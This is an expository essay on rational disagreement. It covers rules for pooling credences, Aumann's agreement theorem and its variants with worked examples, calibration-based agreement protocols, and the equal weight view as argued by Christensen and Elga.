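The strongest general argument for multiplying comes from *Jeffrey Pooling* (Pettigrew and Weisberg 2025). When someone's opinion changes your mind about one thing, your other opinions should change to match. Suppose you are 40% confident that Candidate X will win her seat, and a newspaper columnist who is as competent and well informed as you says 80%. Once you have a new credence that X will win, you also need a new credence that her party will win a majority. A natural method is Jeffrey conditionalization. You keep your old credences that the party will win a majority if X wins and if she loses, and average them, weighted by your new credences that she will win and that she will lose. Conditionalizing on the column would give the same result if the columnist's opinion bears on other matters only through whether X wins.

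Suppose a second column gives a 60% chance to Candidate Y, who is standing for another seat. You should reach the same opinions whichever column you read first. Say you begin with credences of 30% that both candidates will win, 10% that only X will, 20% that only Y will and 40% that neither will, a ratio of 3 : 1 : 2 : 4. If you use the multiplying rule, then after reading the column about X you multiply the possibilities in which she wins by 8 and the others by 2. After reading the column about Y, you multiply the possibilities in which he wins by 6 and the others by 4. In either order, the ratio ends up at 18 : 4 : 3 : 4, so you are 76% confident in X and 72% in Y. If you average each time instead, you end at 59% for Y if you read about X first, and 63% if you read about Y first.

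Hartry Field showed in 1978 that a formula equivalent to multiplying makes the order irrelevant, although he was writing about how to respond to sense experience. Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that multiplying is the only rule that always does so and also meets four conditions:

- If your peer is at 50%, a higher credence of your own gives a higher result.
- If you are both at 50%, you both stay there.
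- The result doesn't jump suddenly as your credence changes gradually.
- Swapping your credence with your peer's makes no difference.

They also assume that the rule depends only on the two credences. They don't claim that these conditions always hold. For example, the last one fails if your peer knows much more than you do, and the order in which you consult people can matter if a pundit gets angry and judges less well after learning that you spoke to a rival first.

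The theorem relies heavily on the condition about 50%. Pettigrew and Weisberg defend the condition with the remark that "two empty heads are no better than one". But two people at 50% may both have evidence. If two friends in Southern California each start out 80% confident that Saturday will be sunny and then drop to 50%, they have each found evidence of cloud, and together they should be at 20%. A rule that multiplies their odds and then divides by the odds at a fixed break-even point, here 80%, would give that answer. It would also give the same result in any order and meet the other three conditions. The theorem is therefore a better argument for multiplying odds than for treating 50% as neutral.

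### The geometric mean

Geometric pooling multiplies the credences in each option, takes the square root and rescales. For a yes-or-no claim, this amounts to taking the geometric mean of the odds, so odds of 2 to 1 and 8 to 1 give 4 to 1. It usually gives something close to the ordinary average:

| Credences announced | Averaging | Geometric pooling | Multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% and 80% | 60% | 62% | 73% |
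| 20% and 80% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% and 60% | 60% | 60% | 69% |
| 97% and 96% | 96.5% | 96.5% | 99.9% |

In *Geometric Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg work out how the rule treats evidence. Suppose you and a friend start with the same prior about a coin's bias, then you see 70 heads in 100 tosses and she sees 30 in a different 100. If you pool your credences about the bias geometrically, you will hold the credences that 50 heads in 100 tosses would support. These reflect the correct overall frequency of heads, but you will be only as confident as if you had seen half the tosses. Multiplying your credences would take all 200 into account.

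Geometric pooling is better than multiplying if you pool more than once. Suppose you and your friend each toss the coin once and pool, then toss again and pool again. You get a head and then a tail, and she gets two tails. Multiplying both times counts the first two tosses twice, so you end up as though you had seen two heads in six tosses. Geometric pooling keeps the correct proportion of one head in four, although you will again be as confident as if you had seen half the tosses.

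This loss of evidence explains a puzzling result from simulations by the philosopher Igor Douven. In his communities of 50 agents, each agent repeatedly tossed a coin in private, updated, and then pooled credences about its bias with the others. Communities that used geometric pooling were more accurate if their members broke Bayes' rule by giving a bonus to whichever hypothesis best fitted the latest toss. Pettigrew and Weisberg point out that with 50 agents, geometric pooling leaves everyone with a fiftieth of the evidence, and overreacting to your own toss partly makes up for this. They prove that treating each toss as if it were 50 identical tosses would do better on average than the bonus. When they reran the simulation with five agents, those who followed Bayes' rule did best.

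Geometric pooling also gives averaging some support, because the two rules sometimes agree about predictions. Suppose you and your friend have seen the same number of tosses and both began by treating every bias as equally likely. If you pool your credences about the bias geometrically, the resulting credence that the next toss will land heads is exactly the average of your individual credences in heads. Those individual credences already reflect the frequencies each of you has seen, so averaging them comes close to using the overall frequency.

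### Strong opinions and overconfident people

Levinstein's *With All Due Respect* (2015) argues that if you want your credences to be accurate, you should expect to give a peer equal weight on average over many disagreements. In a single disagreement, however, if you think you are both reliable, you should usually give more weight to whoever has the stronger opinion rather than meet in the middle.

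When you combine credences by multiplying, the weight your peer gets depends on what the two credences are. If you are at 40% and she is at 90%, you go to 86%, which in effect gives her about nine tenths of the weight. If you were at 90% and she were at 40%, you would still go to 86%, but you would give yourself about nine tenths of the weight. An average with fixed weights would give her the same weight in both cases.

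Giving more weight to stronger opinions is risky when people are overconfident. Mulligan (2026), in *The Rational Response to Excessive Confidence*, argues that the existing conciliatory rules give the wrong results when the other person is certain or almost certain. Suppose your credence is 10% and a peer tells you theirs is 99.99%. Averaging raises yours to 55%, and multiplying raises it to 99.9%. Someone who says 99.99% about everything could therefore shift your credence a lot under either rule. If one peer says 100% and another says 0%, multiplying gives no answer.

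Mulligan recommends a Bayesian approach, which can allow for several people, different levels of competence, and opinions that depend on one another. His earlier paper, *The Epistemology of Disagreement*, describes this as modeling the situation instead of applying a fixed formula. In the example, you would ask how much more often this person says "99.99%" when he is right than when he is wrong. If it is nine times as often, you should go from 10% to 50%, and if it is three times as often, to 25%. The formulas were meant to let you avoid this likelihood ratio, but a rough guess at it is much less work than settling 300,000 credences in advance, and it is safer than accepting an extreme number as it stands.

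### Pushing averages towards the extremes

Forecasting researchers have tested some of these rules on real opinions and often find that the average of a group's forecasts becomes more accurate when it is moved closer to 0% or 100%, which is called extremizing. Jonathan Baron and co-authors gave two reasons for this in 2014. Random errors pull averages towards the middle, because someone whose considered opinion is 95% can easily report 75% by mistake but can't report 115%. Forecasters also give more moderate forecasts because they know that they lack some of the relevant information, but the group as a whole has more of it than any one member.

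In the same year, Ville Satopää and co-authors published a formula that takes the geometric mean of the forecasters' odds and raises it to a power. A power of 1 gives geometric pooling, and a power equal to the number of forecasters gives multiplication. They tested the formula on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people, and it did better than several widely used rules. The best powers were above 1 but far below the number of forecasters, as you would expect if the forecasters shared much, but not all, of their information.

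When a group's credences are combined by raising the geometric mean of their odds to a power, the best power for one group may be wrong for another. For five forecasters who all started at 50%, the right power is 1 if they have read the same article and 5 if each has separate evidence.

A formula like this also moves the combined credence away from 50%, which may be the wrong direction. Suppose two forecasters both know that a type of event happens 10% of the time, and each finds separate evidence that raises her credence to 30%. Their combined credence should be about 62%. Squaring their odds gives 16%, because the formula treats a credence of 30% as evidence against the event, even though both forecasters found evidence for it.

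## What repeated announcements achieve

The rules for combining credences use each person's number once. In a conversation, though, you can revise your credence after hearing your friend's 80% and tell her the result, she can do the same, and you can both continue without ever giving a reason. Economists have studied such exchanges since the 1970s. Their main finding is that, under strong assumptions, two people can't end the exchange knowing that their credences differ.

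Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for a claim are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. This holds even if the two people have quite different information and neither knows what the other's information is.

### Aumann's theorem and its proof

Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Aaronson (2015), in *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, uses a puzzle to show how much this adds to ordinary knowledge. In the smallest version, two children both have muddy foreheads, and each can see the other's forehead but not her own. If a teacher asks whether they know that their own forehead is muddy, neither does, however often he asks. Then he announces that at least one of them is muddy. Both children knew that already, but neither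 knew that the other knew it. The first time he asks after the announcement, neither child knows whether she is muddy. The second time, both do, because each reasons that if her own forehead were clean, the other would have known the first time.

To prove the theorem, list all the possible states of the world. Each person's information sorts the states into groups, so that she can tell which group the true state is in but can't tell the states within a group apart. Call the two people Bob and Carly. The proof then takes four steps:

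1. Start from the true state. Add every state that Bob can't tell apart from it, then every state that Carly can't tell apart from any of those, then go back to Bob, and continue until there is nothing left to add. Call the resulting set S. It contains every state that Bob thinks Carly might think Bob might think possible, and so on, so a fact is common knowledge exactly when it holds throughout S.
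2. S consists of whole groups of Bob's, because step 1 would have added the rest of any group that it had only partly included. For the same reason, S consists of whole groups of Carly's.
3. Suppose it is common knowledge that Bob's credence in the claim is 40%. Then he would have a credence of 40% in every one of his groups in S. The claim therefore takes up 40% of the prior probability of each group, and so 40% of the prior probability of S.
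4. The same reasoning applies to Carly. If her credence is common knowledge, it also equals the claim's share of S. Since they share a prior, S has only one such share, and their credences must be equal.

Step 3 uses the same arithmetic as this school example. If 40% of the pupils in every class walk to school, then 40% of all the pupils do. So if the school also divides the same pupils into houses, the share who walk can't be 30% in every house.

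Knowing each other's credences is not enough to make two people agree. Aumann gives a case with four equally likely states, a, b, c and d, where the claim is that the state is a or d. Bob can tell only whether the state is one of the first two or one of the last two. Carly can tell only whether it is d. If the true state is a, Bob's credence is 1/2 and Carly's is 1/3, and each can work out the other's. But Carly can't rule out c. If the state were c, Bob would think it might be d, in which case Carly would be certain of the claim. So Carly doesn't know that Bob knows her credence, and their credences can differ.

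### An exchange with nine states

People's credences are seldom common knowledge at first, but announcing them can make them so. John Geanakoplos and Herakles Polemarchakis studied such exchanges in 1982. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, works through an example with nine equally likely states, numbered 1 to 9. Bob learns only which of {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} and {7,8,9} contains the true state, and Carly learns only which of {1,2,3,4}, {5,6,7,8} and {9} does. The claim they are assessing is that the state is 3 or 4, and the true state is 1.

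Bob knows that the state is 1, 2 or 3, so his credence is 1/3. Carly knows that it is 1, 2, 3 or 4, so hers is 1/2. If they take turns announcing their credences, starting with Bob, they say 1/3, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/3.

| Announcement | What it publicly rules out | States left |
|---|---|---|
| Bob: 1/3 | 7, 8 and 9, where he would have said 0 | 1 to 6 |
| Carly: 1/2 | 5 and 6, where she would have said 0 | 1 to 4 |
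| Bob: 1/3 | 4, where he would have said 1 | 1 to 3 |
| Carly: 1/3 | Nothing more | 1 to 3 |

Bob's first announcement gives Carly no new information about the state, since she already knew that it was no higher than 4. Carly's 1/2 gives Bob none either. Bob's second announcement changes Carly's credence, although he only repeats his first. If the state had been 4, Bob would have known at first only that it was 4, 5 or 6. On hearing Carly's 1/2, he would have ruled out 5 and 6 and become certain of the claim. Because he stays at 1/3, Carly can rule out 4, and her credence falls to 1/3. So if someone repeats her number after hearing yours, you may still learn something from the fact that yours didn't change her mind.

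Bob's evidence included all of Carly's, so she was right to end up at his credence, but at first she didn't know that it did. If the state had been 4, the same conversation would have made them both certain. They could also have skipped Bob's first announcement. If Carly had opened with 1/2, Bob would have answered 1/3 and she would have agreed.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023), in *Rational Dialogues*, restate their 1982 result that every such exchange ends in agreement if the number of possible states is finite. Each announcement either publicly rules out a state or rules out nothing, and only finitely many states can be ruled out. Once neither person's announcement can rule out any more, both credences are common knowledge, and by Aumann's theorem they are equal.

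Two people's announcements can follow strange patterns before they settle on a shared credence. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis construct a case in which the two people say 1/4 twice each, apparently in full agreement, and then both say 3/4. In another, one person says 3/4 and the other 1/4, both repeat themselves, and then they agree on 3/4. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis also prove that any finite series of credences could begin a conversation between two perfectly rational people, except that if one announces 0 or 1, the other must agree at once. So a bystander who hears only the numbers can't prove that either person is being stubborn. But the proof shows only that some set of possible states would produce those numbers, and the bystander may still think it very unlikely that the two people are in that situation.

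Further rounds can also reveal how much evidence a stated credence is based on. Aumann imagines two people who begin by treating every bias of a coin as equally likely and then toss it in private. Bob gets three heads and a tail, and Carly gets one head and three tails. Bob's credence that the next toss will land heads is 67%, and Carly's is 33%. But Carly doesn't know how many times Bob tossed the coin, and his credence would also be 67% after a single toss that landed heads.

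Suppose Bob and Carly both know that each was equally likely to make one toss or four. When Bob hears Carly say 33%, he should be about 72% confident that she made a single toss, and his credence in heads drops to 55%. Carly's rises to 45%. If Bob had made only one toss, he would now be at 48%, so Carly can tell from his 55% that he made four. Bob can tell from her 45% that she also made four. In the third round both say 50%, the correct credence given four heads in their eight combined tosses.

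### Agreement without pooled knowledge

In that case the two people ended up with the credence they would have had if they had described all their tosses to each other. Agreeing on a credence doesn't guarantee this. Suppose Bob and Carly each look at a different one of two fair coins, and the claim is that the coins match. Bob sees heads, but Carly's coin could have landed either way, so his credence is 50%. Hers is 50% too. Once they announce these numbers, the numbers are common knowledge, and further announcements won't change them. Yet if they told each other what they had seen, they would know whether the coins match.

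Bob would have said 50% whether he had seen heads or tails, so Carly learns nothing about his coin from his credence. Jane learned more from James's credence because each possible number of heads led to a different one. Jane's and James's tosses were also independent given the claim, but Bob's and Carly's coins aren't. If the coins match and Bob has seen heads, Carly must have seen heads. Each person's evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1, so multiplying the ratios gives 1, even though the two pieces of evidence together settle the claim.

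Even if you and your friend reach the same credence about the bakery, you may still learn a lot by asking for her reasons. She may know that it opens on Mondays only during school holidays, and you may know when the holidays are.

### How long it takes to agree

One reason to doubt that the theorem matters in practice is that the conversation might take absurdly long. Aaronson, a computer scientist, expected to prove that it would, since people can't swap their life experiences with everyone they meet. Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, reports the opposite. For two people with a shared prior to come within ε of each other with a probability of at least 1 − δ, they need to exchange a number of messages of order

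1 ÷ (δ × ε²)

at most. The number doesn't depend on how much either of them knows.

The proof relies on the fact that when two people share a prior and one announces a credence, that person should expect the other's next credence to equal it on average. In the nine-state exchange, when Carly says 1/2, she thinks states 1 to 4 are equally likely. Bob will answer 1/3 in three of them and 1 in the other, which averages 1/2. In Aaronson's example, Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5%, and Alice then tells him she puts it at 90%. She should expect him to move to 90%, adjusted up or down for whatever else he knows, rather than to 10% or 15% out of politeness.

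If two people are far apart, the next message will probably move the listener a long way. Aaronson measures this by the variance of each person's credence, meaning how much it varies across the states that might be true. If there is at least a δ chance that the two are at least ε apart, each message raises the listener's variance by at least δε². Variance never falls as people learn more, and it can't exceed 1/4 because a credence lies between 0 and 1. The two variances together can therefore grow by at most 1/2, so there can be at most 1/(2δε²) such messages. Five hundred messages are always enough for Bob and Carly to get within ten percentage points of each other with 90% probability.

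Five hundred messages is the upper bound, and Bob and Carly needed only four. Aaronson also proves that two-bit messages work as well, up to a constant factor, even though they give only a rough idea of the speaker's credence. But he found cases where repeatedly announcing one's current credence takes nearly as many messages as the bound allows, and a different procedure takes fewer.

Aaronson is less encouraging about the computation required between messages. Carly could interpret Bob's 1/3 only because she knew what he would have said in every other state. Aaronson designed a procedure that lets people with limited computing power imitate perfect Bayesians, but the number of steps grows exponentially with 1/(δ³ε⁶), and that quantity is a billion for the accuracy above. He says the procedure isn't practical. Agreement also takes little communication partly because the shared credence need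 not be sensible. Two people who ignored their evidence and both chose 50% would agree without exchanging any messages.

### Nearly common priors and nearly common knowledge

The theorem would be of little use if it failed as soon as its assumptions were slightly false. Suppose first that Bob and Carly's priors differ a little. In Aumann's proof, each person's credence then equals their own prior probability of the claim given S, so their credences differ by exactly as much as those prior probabilities do.

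Hellman's *Almost Common Priors* turns this into a general bound. For two people, his "prior distance" amounts to the largest gap between their priors on any claim, and he proves that their commonly known credences can't differ by more than that. If common knowledge rules out no states and their priors never differ by more than five percentage points, their commonly known credences won't either.

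People who start with different priors can end up with the credences that a shared prior would have given them. In Hellman's example there are eight states. Bob's prior gives 1/9 to each of states 1 to 6 and 1/6 to each of the other two. Carly's gives 1/16 to each of states 1 to 4 and 3/16 to each of the rest. Bob then learns which of {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} and {7,8} contains the true state, and Carly learns whether it is in the first four or the last four. Each of them now treats the remaining states as equally likely, as they would if both had started with a uniform prior, so they can't knowingly disagree. Hellman therefore measures the distance between the closest priors that could have led to people's present credences, which may not be the priors they started with.

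Bach and Perea, in *Agreeing to Disagree with Lexicographic Prior Beliefs*, show how small differences in priors can lead to very large differences in credence. Their example can be told as a detective story. Bob and Carly are both 99% confident that the butler did it. Bob gives the remaining 1% to the cook, and Carly gives it to the gardener, so their priors differ by at most one percentage point on any claim. Then they learn together that the butler was abroad. Bob becomes certain that the cook did it, Carly becomes certain that the gardener did, and both credences are common knowledge.

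This is consistent with Hellman, because only the difference between the priors within S matters. Once the butler's alibi is common knowledge, S contains only the cook and the gardener, and the two priors differ as much as possible over those two. People who agree on the likely possibilities can therefore still agree to disagree when something unlikely becomes common knowledge.

The other assumption to relax is common knowledge. Suppose Bob and Carly are not certain of each other's credences, but each is at least 95% confident of them, each is at least 95% confident that they both are, and so on. Dov Monderer and Dov Samet called this common p-belief, with p equal to 95% in this case. Pacuit and Yang (2025), in *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures*, state the theorem that Monderer and Samet proved and Zvika Neeman later sharpened. If people share a prior and their credences in a claim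 are common p-belief, those credences differ by at most 1 − p. So if Bob and Carly share a prior, their credences are within five percentage points of each other.

With enough possible states, two people can know each other's credences, know that they know them, and so on through a hundred levels, and still be at 75% and 25%. They end up closer together if they are nearly sure of each other's credences at every level than if they are completely sure only up to some level.

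### Assumptions that Aumann left unstated

Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, points out that Aumann's proof needs more than a shared prior and common knowledge of two credences. Four other things have to be common knowledge as well:

- which prior the two people share
- that each of them updates by conditionalization
- that anyone who knows something knows that she knows it
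- that they update only on things that are true

Lederman drops these assumptions one at a time. In each case he describes people who share a prior, conditionalize, know what they know and update only on truths, but one of these four facts about them isn't common knowledge. Their credences are common knowledge and still differ.

Suppose Bob and Carly both begin at 50%. Bob finds evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 and goes to 67%. Carly finds separate evidence with a ratio of 1/2 and goes to 33%. If each knew the other's prior, they would both end at 50%. But when Carly announces 33%, Bob thinks it equally likely that she began at 50% and found evidence against the claim, or began at 33% and found nothing. In the first case he should be at 50%, and in the second he should stay at 67%, so he goes to 58%. Carly reasons the same way and goes to 42%. They learn nothing from announcing these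 new numbers, because Bob would have said 58% whether he had begun at 50% and found evidence or begun at 67% and found none. They remain about 17 points apart, even though they began with the same prior and their credences are common knowledge.

Step 3 of the proof fails here. S now includes states in which Bob began with a different prior, so his groups no longer add up to a single share of S.

Scientists who have read each other's work for decades still disagree openly, and so do jurors after a long deliberation. Some economists and philosophers take this as proof that sensible people must have different priors. Lederman defends uniqueness by replying that the usual reasons for thinking that rational people share a prior don't show that they know which prior they share. The scientists may have the same prior and still disagree, because they can't be sure that they have it.

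Collins, in *How We Can Agree to Disagree*, argues more radically that the theorem is correct but vacuous. Rational people sometimes become certain of falsehoods through bad luck rather than bad reasoning, so he replaces common knowledge with common belief, which may be mistaken. In his example, the claim is that the first of three states is the true one. Bob thinks all three are equally likely. Carly has ruled out the third, as she would have even if it had been true, and thinks the other two equally likely. Bob's credence in the claim is therefore 1/3 and Carly's is 1/2. Both credences are common belief, and they differ because Bob thinks Carly may have been wrong to rule out the third state.

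Collins argues that people who can be wrong in this way can't have equal priors. Carly can't coherently give any credence to the possibility that she is now certain of something false, and he thinks her prior for it should be zero too. Bob has no such reason to give it zero credence. Since everyone can make mistakes that other people can predict, the theorem's assumption of a common prior is never true of people who think about each other's beliefs.

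An economist could answer that nobody needs to become certain of anything false. If James might have miscounted his heads, his evidence is that he counted four, which is true even if there were only three. He and Jane can then share a prior that allows for miscounting. Collins expects this answer and compares it with phenomenalism, a failed philosophical programme that tried to construct all our knowledge of objects out of how things seem to us. The comparison looks too pessimistic for coin tosses, because Jane and James need only a rough error rate. It is more convincing for a juror who has become certain that a witness was lying but couldn't describe how the witness seemed to him in terms his colleagues could assess. "Vacuous" is therefore too strong, but the theorem doesn't apply to many ordinary disputes.

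Aumann anticipated part of this in 1976, when he wrote that people who respect each other's acumen may still disagree because each suspects the other of systematic biases.

### Agreement without a common prior

Nobody can inspect another person's prior, and the conditions on Lederman's list are even harder to verify. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces these requirements with a condition that anyone could check against a record of past conversations. Its example is a doctor and a machine-learning model that make predictions about a new patient each day. The model has learned from far more patients than the doctor has seen, but the doctor can notice things that are hard to record as data, such as how the patient reacts to touch. The two take turns announcing predictions until they are within ε of each other, and then they learn the outcome.

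The condition is called conversation calibration. If the model is calibrated in this sense, the event happened on 30% of the days on which the doctor said 50% in the second round and the model answered 30% in the third. The same has to hold for every round and every pair of numbers. The doctor's replies have to meet the same condition, and neither party needs a prior.

Collina and colleagues prove that if both parties meet this condition over a long enough period, they will agree to within ε on all but a fraction δ of the days, after at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds. On the days just described, the average squared error of the model's 30% was lower than that of the doctor's 50% by 0.04, the square of the gap between the two numbers. Each reply to a prediction more than ε away reduces the error in this way. Since the error can't fall below zero, large disagreements can't last, and the longer a conversation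 goes on, the more accurate the final prediction becomes.

Bayesians with a correct shared prior automatically meet the condition, so the theorem covers Aaronson's case and many others. Collina and colleagues also give an efficient method for making any predictive model meet it, no matter who the model is talking to. The method can't make the doctor meet it, so her calibration remains an assumption, although a much weaker one than perfect rationality. In one version, she and the model each name the treatment that looks best to them instead of stating a number, and they reach approximate agreement within 1/(εδ) rounds.

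The guarantee covers a long series of similar cases with known outcomes, so it suits medicine and weather forecasting better than a single question about a bakery or a trial. It also doesn't ensure that the parties pool what they know. If Bob and Carly looked at a new pair of coins every day, they would both say 50% every time and be perfectly calibrated. *Collaborative Prediction* (2025) looks for conditions under which agreement does pool the parties' information. Rafael Frongillo and co-authors had already found one, roughly that each party's information is worth less to someone who already has the other's. The two coins are the opposite case, because each is useless without the other. The newer paper's condition is strictly weaker, so it covers more cases.

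### Whether persistent disagreement is dishonest

In *Are Disagreements Honest?*, the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson argue from Aumann's theorem that honest people who want the truth and share a prior would not knowingly disagree, yet people do so all the time. Their disagreements also don't look like rational exchanges. As Aaronson notes, if a friend gives a liberal opinion and you reply with a more conservative one, her next opinion will almost certainly be more liberal than yours. If you were Bayesians with a shared prior, you should expect it to equal yours on average.

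People who still disagree may defend themselves by saying that they have different priors. Aaronson summarises Cowen and Hanson's answer, which is related to Hanson's argument about the origins of priors. They argue that something must have caused the difference, such as a different career, different friends or a different kindergarten teacher. The two people had the same prior before the earliest of these influences, and a Bayesian should treat their later experience as information. A genetic influence would raise the same doubt as Hanson's gene for optimism.

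Cowen and Hanson think most disagreements survive because each person assumes he reasons better than the other. Aaronson cites a survey in which 94% of professors rated themselves better than their average colleague. People disapprove of such self-flattery in others. Cowen and Hanson conclude that typical disagreements are dishonest, in the sense that people break standards they claim to uphold, often without admitting it to themselves.

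One reply comes from Lederman's cases, in which Bob and Carly were stuck at 58% and 42% although both had told the truth and neither thought they were the better judge. They disagreed because neither knew the other's prior. Aumann suggested that two people can also disagree honestly if each has some reason to suspect the other of bias. This defence is weaker, because each must then explain why the other is more likely to be biased.

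If Aaronson's bound is any guide, a lack of computing power explains continued disagreement better than a lack of time does. Nobody can work out what a friend would have said in every possible state of the world, so people may keep disagreeing without being dishonest. Aaronson treats the theorem as an ideal, not as proof that people who disagree are dishonest, and suggests asking yourself whether you would still defend an opinion if you had been born as someone else.

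He also thinks some conversations come close to the ideal. He has often seen two mathematicians arguing furiously at a blackboard, and found them five minutes later arguing just as furiously with their positions reversed. In politics, he says, the best one usually sees is a series of grudging concessions, which is more like haggling. But the mathematicians have an advantage over Bob and Carly, because they show each other their arguments as well as their credences.

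## The equal weight view and the argument for it

So far, another person's credence has mostly mattered because it pointed to evidence you hadn't seen. When a strict peer disagrees with you, the disagreement is a sign that one of you has reasoned badly. On the equal weight view, you should think you are as likely as she is to have made the mistake, even if your reasoning was in fact perfect.

### Two answers to one sum

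Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, gives the standard example. You and four friends share a restaurant bill. You can all see the total, and you agree to add a 20% tip and split the cost evenly. You and one of your friends each do the sum in your heads. You become highly confident that each share is $43, and she becomes just as confident that it is $45. The two of you have done this many times and nearly always agree, and when you don't, she is right as often as you are. Neither of you is tired, has drunk more than the other, or feels more or less sure than usual. Christensen thinks you should now consider $43 and $45 about equally likely.

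Justin (2025), in *More Hope for Conciliationism*, has a similar case with figures that make the reasoning easier to follow. You and Rory are copy-editors who work to a strict style guide, and you each count the mistakes in the same article. You find 76 and she finds 70. Suppose that 100 such articles would turn out like this:

| Result | Articles |
|---|---|
| You agree and are both right | 80 |
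| You agree and are both wrong | 10 |
| You disagree and you are right | 5 |
| You disagree and Rory is right | 5 |

Before Rory speaks, you should be 85% confident in your count. Once you know she disagrees, only the last two rows are possible, and you should be 50% confident. If she had agreed, you should have become 89% confident, because you are both right in 80 of the 90 articles on which you agree.

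Christensen argues that being able to follow your own reasoning but not your peer's gives you no advantage. Suppose two equally good weather forecasters study the same data, and one arrives at 55% for rain and the other at 45%. If they had been asked beforehand who would more likely be mistaken in such a case, each would have said that they were equally likely to be, even though she knew she would have convincing reasoning of her own by then. So having that reasoning now gives her no reason to change her answer. Similarly, if your watch says 4:10 and a friend's equally good watch says 4:20, the fact that yours is on your wrist doesn't make it more likely to be right.

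### A share larger than the bill

Now suppose your friend says that each share is $450, which is more than the whole bill. Christensen thinks you should hardly move from $43, although your friend's record is as good as before.

Christensen shows that this can't be explained just by how sure you are that $450 is wrong. Suppose your friend has a ticket in a million-ticket lottery, and to find its number you add up three six-digit numbers printed on it. You add them and find that the ticket has lost. She adds them and says that it has won. You were more than 99.9999% confident that it had lost, but now you should be much less confident. Suppose each of you gets such sums wrong one time in a hundred, and that a wrong answer is equally likely to be any of a million numbers. If the ticket won, a one-in-a-million event happened and you made a mistake. If it lost, she made a mistake and happened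 to get the winning number, which is also a one-in-a-million event. The two explanations are equally likely, so you should be 50% confident that the ticket lost.

The $450 case is different because you and your friend reached your opinions of that figure in different ways. You know that a fifth of a bill can't be more than the bill, and checking an answer against that fact goes wrong far less often than mental arithmetic. If you had come up with $450 yourself, the check would have made you reject it. You have no reason to think your friend made the same check, so she is much more likely than you to have made a mistake.

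### What Elga's formula requires

Elga states the equal weight view as a rule about conditional probability. When you find that someone disagrees with you, ask how likely you would have thought it that you would be right, supposing that the two of you disagreed in circumstances like these. That is how confident you should be now:

P(you are right, now) = P*(you are right | you disagree, in circumstances C)

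Here P* stands for what Elga calls your prior opinion, which is the opinion you have once you set aside your own reasoning on the disputed question and whatever you know of your friend's. He doesn't mean an opinion you held earlier, since you may have settled the question before you had any view about her. He compares setting this reasoning aside to saying what you think of Jennifer Lopez, leaving out what you have read in the tabloids.

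The circumstances can include how much coffee each of you has drunk, how much scratch paper you had, how confident you both felt, and how absurd each of you finds the other's answer. Suppose you know that your friend can't think straight in hot weather, and you were already 80% confident that she would be the one in error if you disagreed on a hot day. If you then disagree on a hot day, you should be 80% confident that she is wrong. The rule therefore also covers people you consider better or worse judges than yourself, and "equal weight" describes only the case where your prior confidence that the other person would be the one in error is 50%.

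Elga uses the circumstances of the disagreement to explain the absurd restaurant bill, where the two answers in his version are $28 and $280. Before doing the sum, you would have thought you and your peer equally likely to be right if you disagreed. But you would have thought yourself much more likely to be right if you disagreed and her answer struck you as insane. He then supposes that she finds your answer equally insane, and that in past disputes of this kind each of you has had to concede about half the time. In that case, he says, you should think she is just as likely to be right as you are.

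Bogardus (2009), in *A Vindication of the Equal-Weight View*, accepts equal weight but finds this verdict deeply implausible. He argues that you can just see that a share can't exceed the bill, so your friend has either missed something obvious or suffered some mental malfunction, and in either case isn't your peer at that moment. But Elga's verdict seems right about the case he describes, because someone who had been wrong half the time about whether a part can be larger than the whole would have good reason to doubt what she could "just see". The verdict is hard to accept mainly because hardly anyone has such a record.

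### Why this need not mean averaging

In its more general form, Elga's rule says that your credence in the disputed claim should equal your prior credence in it, conditional on what you have learned about how you and the other person evaluated it. The rule doesn't require averaging the two credences. Suppose again that two jurors hear the same testimony and reach credences of 0.6 and 0.8 in the defendant's guilt. The first should ask how likely guilt is given that he arrives at 0.6 and she arrives at 0.8. If both tend to keep their credences moderate for fear of having misjudged the witnesses, the answer could be above 0.8. If she tends to exaggerate, it could be below 0.7.

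Christensen suggested in 2007 that peers should come close to splitting the difference. In his argument, you and a colleague are doctors choosing between diagnoses A and B. You are 65% confident in A, and she is 65% confident in B. If you knew that she was slightly more reliable than you, you should treat the patient for B, which means moving more than halfway towards her. So when you are equally reliable, it seems you should move exactly halfway. The argument is persuasive, but the two credences in A, 65% and 35%, add up to 100%, and in such cases multiplying the odds gives 50%, just as averaging does.

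In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, Christensen later rejected splitting the difference as a general rule because of cases like this one: a doctor who is 97% confident in a dosage should become more confident when her colleague says 96%. Her new credence is higher than both original credences, but it still gives the colleague's opinion equal weight.

### The argument from many disagreements

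Elga's main argument is that anyone who gives her own opinion extra weight could turn mere disagreement into evidence of her own superiority. It goes as follows:

1. You and a friend judge horse races, and you regard her as a peer. If you disagree about a race, you think each of you is equally likely to be mistaken.
2. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that whenever you disagree you may be 70% confident that you are right.
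3. You compare verdicts on a long series of races, and nobody tells you which horses won. You should become almost certain that you were right in most of your disagreements. If there were 100, the chance comes to more than 99.99%.
4. A person who is right in most disagreements is probably the better judge, so you should become almost certain that you are better than your friend.
5. But it is absurd to conclude this just from noticing that you disagreed.
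6. So you may not be 70% confident, and the same argument works for any other figure above 50%. A parallel argument rules out figures below 50%.

Philosophers call this kind of reasoning bootstrapping. A person would also be bootstrapping if she looked at many walls, noted each time that the wall was the colour it seemed, and concluded that her colour vision was reliable.

The argument starts by defining a peer. Given that definition, if you learned only that you and your friend disagreed, conditionalization alone would make you 50% confident that you were right. Elga's opponents think you have learned more than that, because you also watched the race or worked through the evidence. The rest of the argument has to show that this doesn't entitle you to favour yourself.

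The second step describes someone who favours her own opinion because it is hers. A rival view, which Elga calls the right-reasons view, allows extra weight only to the person who in fact judged the evidence correctly. Elga replies that this makes no difference, because even if you had judged the races far better than your friend, comparing your verdicts with hers wouldn't show it.

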